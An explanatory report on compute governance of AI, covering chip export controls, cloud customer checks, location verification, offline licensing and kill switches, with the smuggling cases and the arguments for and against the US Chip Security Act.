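# Public and Political Support for Governing AI Through Chips and Computing Power

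## How AI chips can be monitored or restricted

AI chips are processors used to train or run large AI models, such as the data-centre GPUs made by the American company Nvidia. Developers of the most advanced models need tens of thousands of them, and governments have come to see controlling the chips as a way to regulate AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China. More recent proposals would monitor chips after they are sold by checking who rents them, where they are and what they are computing. A few would let someone other than the owner turn them off.

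Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in total arithmetic operations. Compute controls are rules on who may buy, rent or use large amounts of it. Some of these rules, such as export licence requirements, need no special features in the chip. Others depend on an on-chip mechanism, which is hardware or software on the chip that reports on or restricts its use.

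### Why chips are a point of control

Training a large model takes data, algorithms and compute. People can easily copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for hardware rules on this difference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a study of whether engineers could build the mechanisms that policy papers propose, divides the point into three properties. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because a government can keep chips from a buyer, and quantifiable because one can count operations and use the total as a rough proxy for what a model can do.

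The concentrated supply chain also gives governments leverage. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML is a leading supplier of chipmaking machines. Most of the important firms are in the United States or allied countries. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones, cars or most computers. The most important buyers are also few, since a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

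Even with these mechanisms, compute is an imperfect means of governing AI. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of chips, and developers can make a training run harder to detect by spreading it over several sites. Ansari also argues that the concentration of chip manufacturing, on which this leverage depends, will not last indefinitely, and that the more ambitious mechanisms may take about as long to develop as the concentration takes to fade.

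### Three senses of acceptability

Calling a compute control acceptable can mean that the public says it supports the measure, that lawmakers will enact it, or that companies and buyers will comply with it. Each depends on a different group of people, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Poll respondents don't have to act on their answers and may be hearing of the measure for the first time. Legislators vote on it as part of a package, after lobbying by firms that know it in detail. A data centre manager in Malaysia has no vote in the United States but has some choice of supplier.

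On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make some foreign customers install software that can track where their processors are. No tracking law was in force, but Congress was pressing the company hard over smuggling. An industry group to which Nvidia belongs had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia had also fought a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) recounts that in 2025 the company led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that removed the act from the annual US defence bill. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with a base in Malaysia called the new American export rules another hurdle and worried that they vilified a whole region, but said his firm would certainly adopt the software if doing so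 got its customers approved for chips.

### The measures in order of intrusiveness

The table starts with measures that affect only the sale of a chip and ends with measures that can stop a chip from working. The order is approximate because much depends on how a government would use each measure.

| Measure | What it does | Who operates it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Permits or blocks a sale abroad | US Commerce Department | In use |
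| Customer checks | Establish who is renting compute | Cloud providers and data centres | New US rule issued in November 2026 |
| Location verification | Tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is | Chip designer or a trusted third party | Nvidia software in use; no legal mandate yet |
| Offline licensing | Lets a chip work fully only with a valid, expiring licence | Whoever issues the licences | Design proposals |
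| Limits on linking | Cap the number of chips in one cluster | Chip designer, within limits a regulator sets | Research proposals |
| Workload checks | Report what, or how much, a chip computes | Cloud providers; in some designs, circuits on the chip | Partly available in clouds; secure on-chip versions need research |
| Shut-off | Disables or slows a chip | Whoever holds the command | No US mandate; Nvidia says its chips have none |

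#### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Exporters need a licence to send chips above its performance thresholds to certain destinations. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that the restrictions also cover companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they receive the goods. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese customers case by case, although Nvidia has since said that it stopped making such sales. In November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (moving a lawfully exported chip to a country or user barred from having it).

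An export licence applies when chips are shipped, but diversion happens afterwards. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, then someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company vanishes. He says shipments range from a handful of GPUs to loads of 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. BIS has few staff and little money to look for diverted chips.

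#### Customer checks by cloud providers

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet. Customer checks, known in banking as "know your customer" rules, require the provider to find out who the renter is, who ultimately owns it and what the computing is for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that such rentals fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule BIS issued in mid-November 2026 a significant departure from that advice.

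According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires a supplier to get an export licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The export rules use this unit to measure a chip's computing speed, and the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). To show that it did not know, the supplier must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide them, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before proceeding. The rule also covers chips already in place if their operator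 later starts renting them to a restricted company.

This measure exists in law and requires no change to the chip. Its weakness is that a customer turned away by one provider can go to another, or rent a small amount of computing power from each, and no common system tracks a customer's total use across providers.

#### Location verification

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. It reports and does not disable. Satellite positioning is the obvious method, but its signals do not get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

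1. A trusted "landmark" server, at a known place, sends a message to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip answers with a reply that it signs with a cryptographic key held in its own hardware, which shows that this particular chip sent the reply.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into a distance. The signal went out and back, so the chip can be no farther away than the speed of the signal multiplied by half the elapsed time.

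Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the limits are 150 km at the speed of light and 100 km in fibre.

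The result shows only that the chip is somewhere within a circle around the server. This protects the owner's privacy to some degree, and it is often enough for export control. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 1,900 km away, or on the Chinese mainland beyond it, even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. The tighter fibre limit assumes that the signal went through fibre. A radio link carries signals at nearly the speed of light, so a cautious inspector would use the larger circle based on that speed.

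Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Suppose that routing the message and computing the signature took 4 of the 10 milliseconds. Over fibre, the chip would then be within 600 km, but the server cannot separate these delays from travel time and must count all 10 milliseconds as travel. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply may mean that the chip was smuggled or only that the network is congested, so any such system needs a procedure for chips that fail to answer in time.

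It also needs servers close enough to the data centres to keep the circles small. IAPS estimates that this would take 100 to 500 new servers worldwide, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The total could be lower, since a demonstration with H100 chips ran on ordinary servers rented from Google, according to Transformer.

The version in commercial use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first announced it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, mainly to watch for overheating, errors and idle machines. According to Nvidia's later technical description, a small open-source program on the customer's computers collects readings and sends them to Nvidia, but cannot change any settings. The service also asks each chip, daily or on demand, for signed proof that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. This proof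 works only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor the older Hopper-generation H100s and H200s but does not offer the proof for them, although the H100 demonstration suggests that this is a limitation of the service more than of the chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system judges location partly from communication delays. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The requirement of November 2026 applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

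#### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence, which is a short digital message signed by the issuer. The chip checks the signature itself, without connecting to the issuer. Each licence allows a set amount of computation or a set period of use, and when that runs out, the chip stops or slows until it receives a new licence. A regulator can therefore stop or slow a smuggled chip without finding it, by withholding the renewal.

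Ansari summarises a design by James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, that scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block independently checks licences and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but each is exposed on the chip's surface, with no common protective casing. Ansari says such on-chip designs still need research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop them and that the chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. On that estimate, a programme that began now would take until the early or mid-2030s to cover most chips in use.

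#### Limits on linking chips into clusters

A single AI chip cannot train a frontier model. Developers connect tens of thousands of chips with very fast links so that they work as one machine. Limiting these connections would therefore restrict the largest training runs without affecting small users. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips, so that each chip could exchange data only with chips for which it held the right keys. An auditor could then confirm the size of a cluster, and a regulator with legal authority could cap it. The chip designer would have to build this in. Encryption would also benefit the chips' owners by making it harder to steal a model or its training data in transit.

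The work behind this proposal came out of an August 2024 workshop, and O'Gara and colleagues present it as a set of open research questions. One difficulty is that a mechanism would have to work with the many different ways developers connect their chips. Another is that methods for training across separate, loosely connected clusters would weaken any limit on the size of one cluster.

#### Checks on what a chip is computing

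Several laws and orders have imposed duties that apply when a training run uses more than a set amount of computation. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These rules rely on developers to report their own figures. No government has an independent technical way to check those figures, but workload checks would provide one.

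The simpler kind of monitoring uses measurements taken outside the chip. Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they draw, because they bill for it. Software can use these records to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. In one test that Ansari cites, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, the customers in that test were not trying to hide their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who are. Power use alone is less informative, since a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as a training run.

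Another kind of monitoring counts operations on the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but engineers built them for debugging and software can access them, so they would do little to stop a determined cheat. A stronger proposal puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor every instruction and all data going to and from the AI chip. This would be easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but it would create a single point of failure, and published work has not yet established how much it would slow the chip down. Counting operations is also more intrusive than checking a chip's location, because records of what a company computes come close to revealing its trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues hope for designs that confirm a narrow claim, such as the total compute used, and reveal nothing else.

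#### Shut-off

A shut-off, often called a kill switch, can disable or slow a chip. A chip with a remote shut-off runs until somebody sends a command, unlike a chip under offline licensing, which stops unless somebody renews its licence. A smuggler could try to avoid the command by keeping the chip off the network, which is one reason designers interested in enforcement have turned to expiring licences.

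A shut-off also comes closest to a backdoor, a hidden or reserved way for someone other than the owner to read from or control a device. In 2025, after Chinese authorities raised questions about its products, Nvidia said that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both are a bad idea. Transformer points out that signal-delay checks need neither, but Nvidia worried that foreign customers would distrust these checks too.

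### What the Chip Security Act would require

Location verification is the closest to becoming American law of the measures that depend on the chip or its owner after export. The original version of the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required every exported advanced AI chip to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. It also called for a study of other mechanisms, including workload checks and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function.

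In June 2026, the bill's supporters offered a looser version as an addition to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). That version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require that each exported AI chip have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism could be signal-delay checks through a landmark server, regular inspections at the customer's site, or regular statements from a trusted American company that it still controls all the chips. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or any physical change to hardware for location checks, and it does not cover chips inside the United States.

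On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the measure in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Eastland reported the next day that the measure had changed little in the negotiations and would require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the NDAA at that point, so the requirement was not law.

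People who have studied the Act closely still disagree about it, and disagree more sharply about measures that would restrict a chip. Part of the dispute is over whether the public supports such controls or only agrees to them when a pollster describes them. Engineers and companies argue over whether the mechanisms would catch a capable smuggler without giving an attacker a new way into the chip. Most of the burden would fall on customers abroad, so much depends on whether they would accept it or switch to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei.

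## The case for requiring exported chips to report their location

Supporters of a location mandate want the United States to know where its AI chips are after they are sold. They argue that smugglers are moving controlled chips to China on a large scale, and that buyers' declarations and occasional site visits cannot catch them. Advanced chips already contain most of what a location check needs, so supporters expect a check to be cheap. They also say officials could approve more exports if they knew where the chips were, because they would no longer have to treat every buyer in a suspect country as a possible smuggler. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, makes most of this argument.

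The argument matters only if China cannot easily replace the chips it fails to get. The Action Fund says that Huawei can make about 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for one Nvidia model, the H20, was estimated at 1.8 million a year. It also says the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent. These figures come from an advocate, but they explain why supporters see each smuggled shipment as a real loss.

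### How much smuggling there is

In May 2025, the month its sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that his company's chips were being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang denied having lied earlier and said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him placing the smuggling far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer".

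After that concession, the dispute is mainly about scale. Court cases provide the strongest evidence, although much of what prosecutors have published is still unproven.

Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company called Hao Global near Houston, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That total does not show how much reached China. The local US attorney said investigators had kept about $100 million worth from going overseas and called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors charged two other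 men in the same investigation and allege that one of them, Fanyue Gong, had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN".

The largest case began in March 2026 with charges against three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded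 guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing of the scheme.

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an intermediary spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They allege that "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme but give no total. Supporters usually call this a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, a figure that counts all of the intermediary's purchases.

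A November 2025 indictment involves far fewer chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes charges against four people who allegedly used a Florida company, Janford Realtor, as a front. Prosecutors say the company never took part in a property deal and that the group sent 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

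Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators find, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used public evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The think tank that published their work, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the full range in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). The Action Fund quotes only the median, which makes the estimate look much firmer than it is.

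A later, higher estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", with 90 percent confidence. This unit expresses a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Epoch AI started from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing, and reasoned that the true total is probably higher because much smuggling goes undetected. Its figure can't be compared directly with the CNAS figure, because Epoch AI measures computing power over several years, while CNAS counts chips in a single year.

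Trade records offer a partial check on other estimates of chip smuggling because they do not depend on indictments or press reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs agencies often record the same goods differently, especially when they pass through a third country, so the gap does not prove smuggling.

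The guilty pleas establish much less smuggling than these estimates suggest. The $160 million in Hsu's case would buy about 6,400 H100s at $25,000 each, a typical price in 2025. That is 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is therefore mostly journalism, unproven charges and statistical inference. Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range is a substantial amount of computing power, and Nvidia no longer denies that the trade exists.

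### Why paperwork and inspections miss it

The Super Micro case also gives supporters their best evidence that the present checks fail. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and the intermediary forged records naming the intermediary as the final user, which got the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff. When Super Micro sent auditors in August 2025, they found a warehouse stocked with dummy servers, non-working copies of machines already in China. The defendants had prepared thousands of them. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies.

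Smugglers had used similar methods before. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told the House science committee in 2025 that some smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines when they heard that an inspection was coming. Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres, because "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

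BIS has little capacity to do better. CNAS (2025) found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and many new export rules in 2022 gave it far more to enforce. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has said that his office catches significant smuggling but that he fears this is "just the tip of the iceberg". More inspectors would solve only part of the problem, since the Commerce Department did send someone to the warehouse with the dummy servers.

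A signal-delay check would have been much harder to fool with dummy servers, because a dummy server has no working chip to sign the reply, and the real chip, once in China, would reply too late or not at all. The check could not have recovered the first shipments, but it might have exposed the intermediary within days and stopped its later orders.

Supporters have weakened this argument by keeping the Chip Security Act flexible. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 lets "periodic on-site audits or inventories" count as a security mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so a smuggler could have time to prepare. The alleged conduct in the Super Micro case fits this concern. The Action Fund defends the option because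 some data centres keep their machines off outside networks, where a signal from a landmark server cannot reach them. Those data centres do need an alternative, but if the Commerce Department accepted announced visits from everyone, the law would not close the gap that supporters cite as the reason to pass it.

### Whether chip companies could comply cheaply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which doubted that chip tracking was feasible, opposed the Act in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, and describes their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review, notes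 that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The evidence that tracking is feasible depends less on his account now that Nvidia offers such a service, which Huang presented to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

Nvidia already offers monitoring to customers who want it. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) concludes from this that the only thing missing is a requirement to use it.

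The cost of location checks also looks small next to the trade they are meant to stop. IAPS's highest estimate for a worldwide network of landmark servers, $12.5 million a year, is about 2.5 percent of the $510 million in servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. That estimate covers only the landmark servers. Chip companies would also have to maintain the software, customers would have to install it, and someone would have to investigate every chip that failed to respond. Supporters have published much less about these costs, which would fall largely on firms outside the United States.

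Supporters do not claim that the checks are perfect, and whether they are accurate and secure enough is a separate dispute. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, accepts that a smuggler could take a chip offline. But he argues that BIS would notice when a chip stopped reporting, and could then concentrate on missing chips and spend less time on those that keep reporting from the right place.

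### Who supports a mandate, and why

The Act's supporters agree on tracking chips but disagree about much else. The leading Republicans among them see a contest with China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, ties the bill to his committee's finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its model with restricted Nvidia chips. In Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, he argues that the measure would protect American industry and jobs as well as limit China's computing power. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked at Huang's hearing whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

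Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, shares the concern about China's military but is also critical of Nvidia and of AI companies generally. In her opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, she accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security and called for limits on "unlimited development of artificial intelligence". Few of her Republican allies on this bill would cite limiting AI development as a reason for supporting it.

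Huang's testimony brought the two parties closer together. After he and Nvidia's general counsel spoke to House committees that week, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company's controls had probably been suited to a maker of video game chips. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) also quotes Moolenaar, who saw a "pattern of disregard for national security". Some current support for a mandate may therefore reflect anger at Nvidia more than confidence in a particular technology.

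Outside Congress, the Heritage Foundation argues that companies should be accountable for knowing where their most sensitive products end up. The Action Fund belongs to an organisation known for its warnings about AI catastrophe, but it argues for this bill by citing military advantage, economic competition and China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Those reasons appeal to lawmakers with little interest in AI safety. Companies that sell location checks or audits have a commercial interest in a mandate, since it would require exporters to buy such services or build their own.

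### Whether verification would lead to more exports

The claim that tracking would open markets matters politically because it gives chip companies and buyers a reason to accept a new burden. The Action Fund says that BIS must now either restrict sales broadly, which pushes customers towards Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales, which lets more chips leak to China. Location checks would let BIS distinguish between buyers, so an honest data centre operator in Malaysia would no longer face restrictions because of a nearby shell company's conduct.

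Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes the most developed case for this requirement. He says the restrictions spread from China and a few other countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries in 2025, partly because BIS could not tell which chips were being diverted through third countries. Under the rules he describes, a firm in a partly restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. A smuggler could set up a new shell company for a few thousand dollars and use the allowance again.

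Burga would cut the licence-free allowance from 1,700 chips to 200 in countries where he sees a high risk of diversion. Chips with approved security features would keep the higher limit, so a company selling them could ship 8.5 times as many without a licence as a competitor whose chips lacked them. It could still ship no more than the current rules allow. Burga says his proposal adds restrictions on less secure chips and removes none, but accepts that other versions could loosen the rules overall. He would offer easier terms only to allies and neutral countries, never to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the checks.

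His proposal therefore supports a narrower claim than the Action Fund's. Verification could spare some buyers from tighter rules that would otherwise apply to everyone, which is different from letting them buy more chips than they can now.

There is some precedent for the broader claim. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. Burga reports that the large American cloud companies now offer services that meet this standard and advertise the fact. BIS has also made one kind of authorisation for foreign data centres depend on whether the operator can show that chips have not left the approved country. In both cases, though, BIS wrote the benefit into the rule. In March 2026 Moolenaar's committee listed the main provisions of the Chip Security Act as location verification, a duty to report suspected diversion and a study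 of further safeguards, none of which obliges BIS to approve a sale.

The bill's supporters have made few promises on this point. Dorsey says that the Act does not reduce the need for strict export controls. The defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would further restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports that Warren, who backs all three bills, summed them up as keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China and tagging every chip that leaves the United States. A lawmaker can support all three without wanting BIS to approve more sales to Malaysia.

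A location check would also fail to address remote use, one of officials' main worries. Scott complained at the hearing about Chinese developers who use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Those chips are where their owners say they are, so they would pass every location check. Officials worried about remote use would still need customer checks.

Better information could even lead to more refusals. Burga suggests that BIS should revise its list of high-risk countries as location data show where diversion happens, and BIS might add countries as well as remove them. BIS would also need staff to make decisions using the data. Burga calls the agency "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and gives this as one reason it has not offered more arrangements of the kind he proposes.

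Malaysia, Thailand and the other countries that came under new licence requirements in November 2026 may soon provide a direct test of whether location reporting makes export licences easier to get. Nvidia now requires some cloud companies abroad to install its tracking software, and the reseller who said he would adopt it expected approvals in return. If customers that install the software get licences from BIS faster, or for larger orders, than similar customers that do not, supporters will have evidence for a claim that so far rests mainly on analogy.

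## The case against a legal mandate

Most opponents of the Chip Security Act say they want smuggling stopped, and many accept that a seller or data centre may have good reasons to check where chips are. They object to Congress making the check compulsory. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade group, grants in ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that companies have "valid commercial reasons" for location verification, but he argues against a government mandate. A smaller group thinks the checks are a mistake whoever orders them. Proof that the checks work and do no harm would answer this group's objection but not Flynn's.

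Much of the organised opposition comes from companies with sales at stake. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, according to Senate testimony by one of its vice presidents, Isaacs (2025). Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Nvidia earned $17 billion from China, or 13 percent of its sales, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia also earns revenue from chips that later owners smuggle. Tracking rules and the other chip measures before Congress could also hurt its competitor AMD, along with Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centres overseas, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Some supporters have a financial interest too. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip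 Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report that six companies specialising in tracking sensitive shipments wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill.

### Remote controls as a security weakness

Nvidia made the best-known security argument in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator questioned it about possible backdoors. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable a chip is a vulnerability, whatever its purpose. A hacker or hostile government that learned to operate it would have the same power as the official meant to use it. Because the control would be in the hardware, the owner could not remove it, and a single flaw could affect every chip of that design. Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attack could do damage well outside AI laboratories. The company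 compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the serious flaws that researchers found in the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access.

This is a strong argument against a shut-off, but the Chip Security Act does not mandate one, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) noted. Nvidia even approves of some monitoring. In its statement, the company rejects the comparison between a kill switch and a phone's "find my phone" feature because the phone feature is optional software that the user controls, and it says it has always supported such software.

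The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to location checks. American government agencies, armed forces and infrastructure operators use the same chips as foreign customers. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism could locate these users' machines and might find a way to disrupt them. Later versions of the mechanism might fix the flaw but leave it in older chips. American users would be exposed if the mechanism were built into every chip, but if the law required only customers abroad to install a separate program, American users could decline to install it.

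The centre also fears that location checks would lead to stronger controls. It points to the Senate bill's study of further mechanisms, and to more restrictive designs that the think tanks RAND and CNAS proposed in 2024. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has given this fear some basis. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he plans to introduce such a licensing bill next year. A location law would not authorise a licensing scheme, but it would give officials an inventory of chips and a routine for checking them, which such a scheme could build on.

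The centre has some connection to the industry, since its website also carries news of the Cybersecurity Coalition, which joined chip companies in lobbying against the bill. Alec Muffett, a blogger with no evident stake in chip sales, is just as hostile to it. In a short post, *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, he says the bill would invite supply-chain attacks and intrusions like those of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American phone networks, "to no great benefit". He does not explain how such an attack would work, so his post shows only that the worry exists outside the industry.

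### How a harmless requirement could cost trust

Flynn says that allies increasingly worry about the security, privacy and reliability of American technology, and he calls those worries "unfounded". But he expects a mandate for location checks to make them worse, because it would give the impression that the US government was tightening its control over American chips and the services that run on them. Chinese companies could then advertise their own products as "tracking-free". A customer might accept slower chips to avoid the American requirement, even if the checks did no harm.

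He adds that some governments are already replacing American software with open-source programs or banning some of it from official use. He also objects that the version of the bill before the House committee in early 2026 raised the possibility of workload checks, which buyers might reasonably refuse even if they could tolerate a location check.

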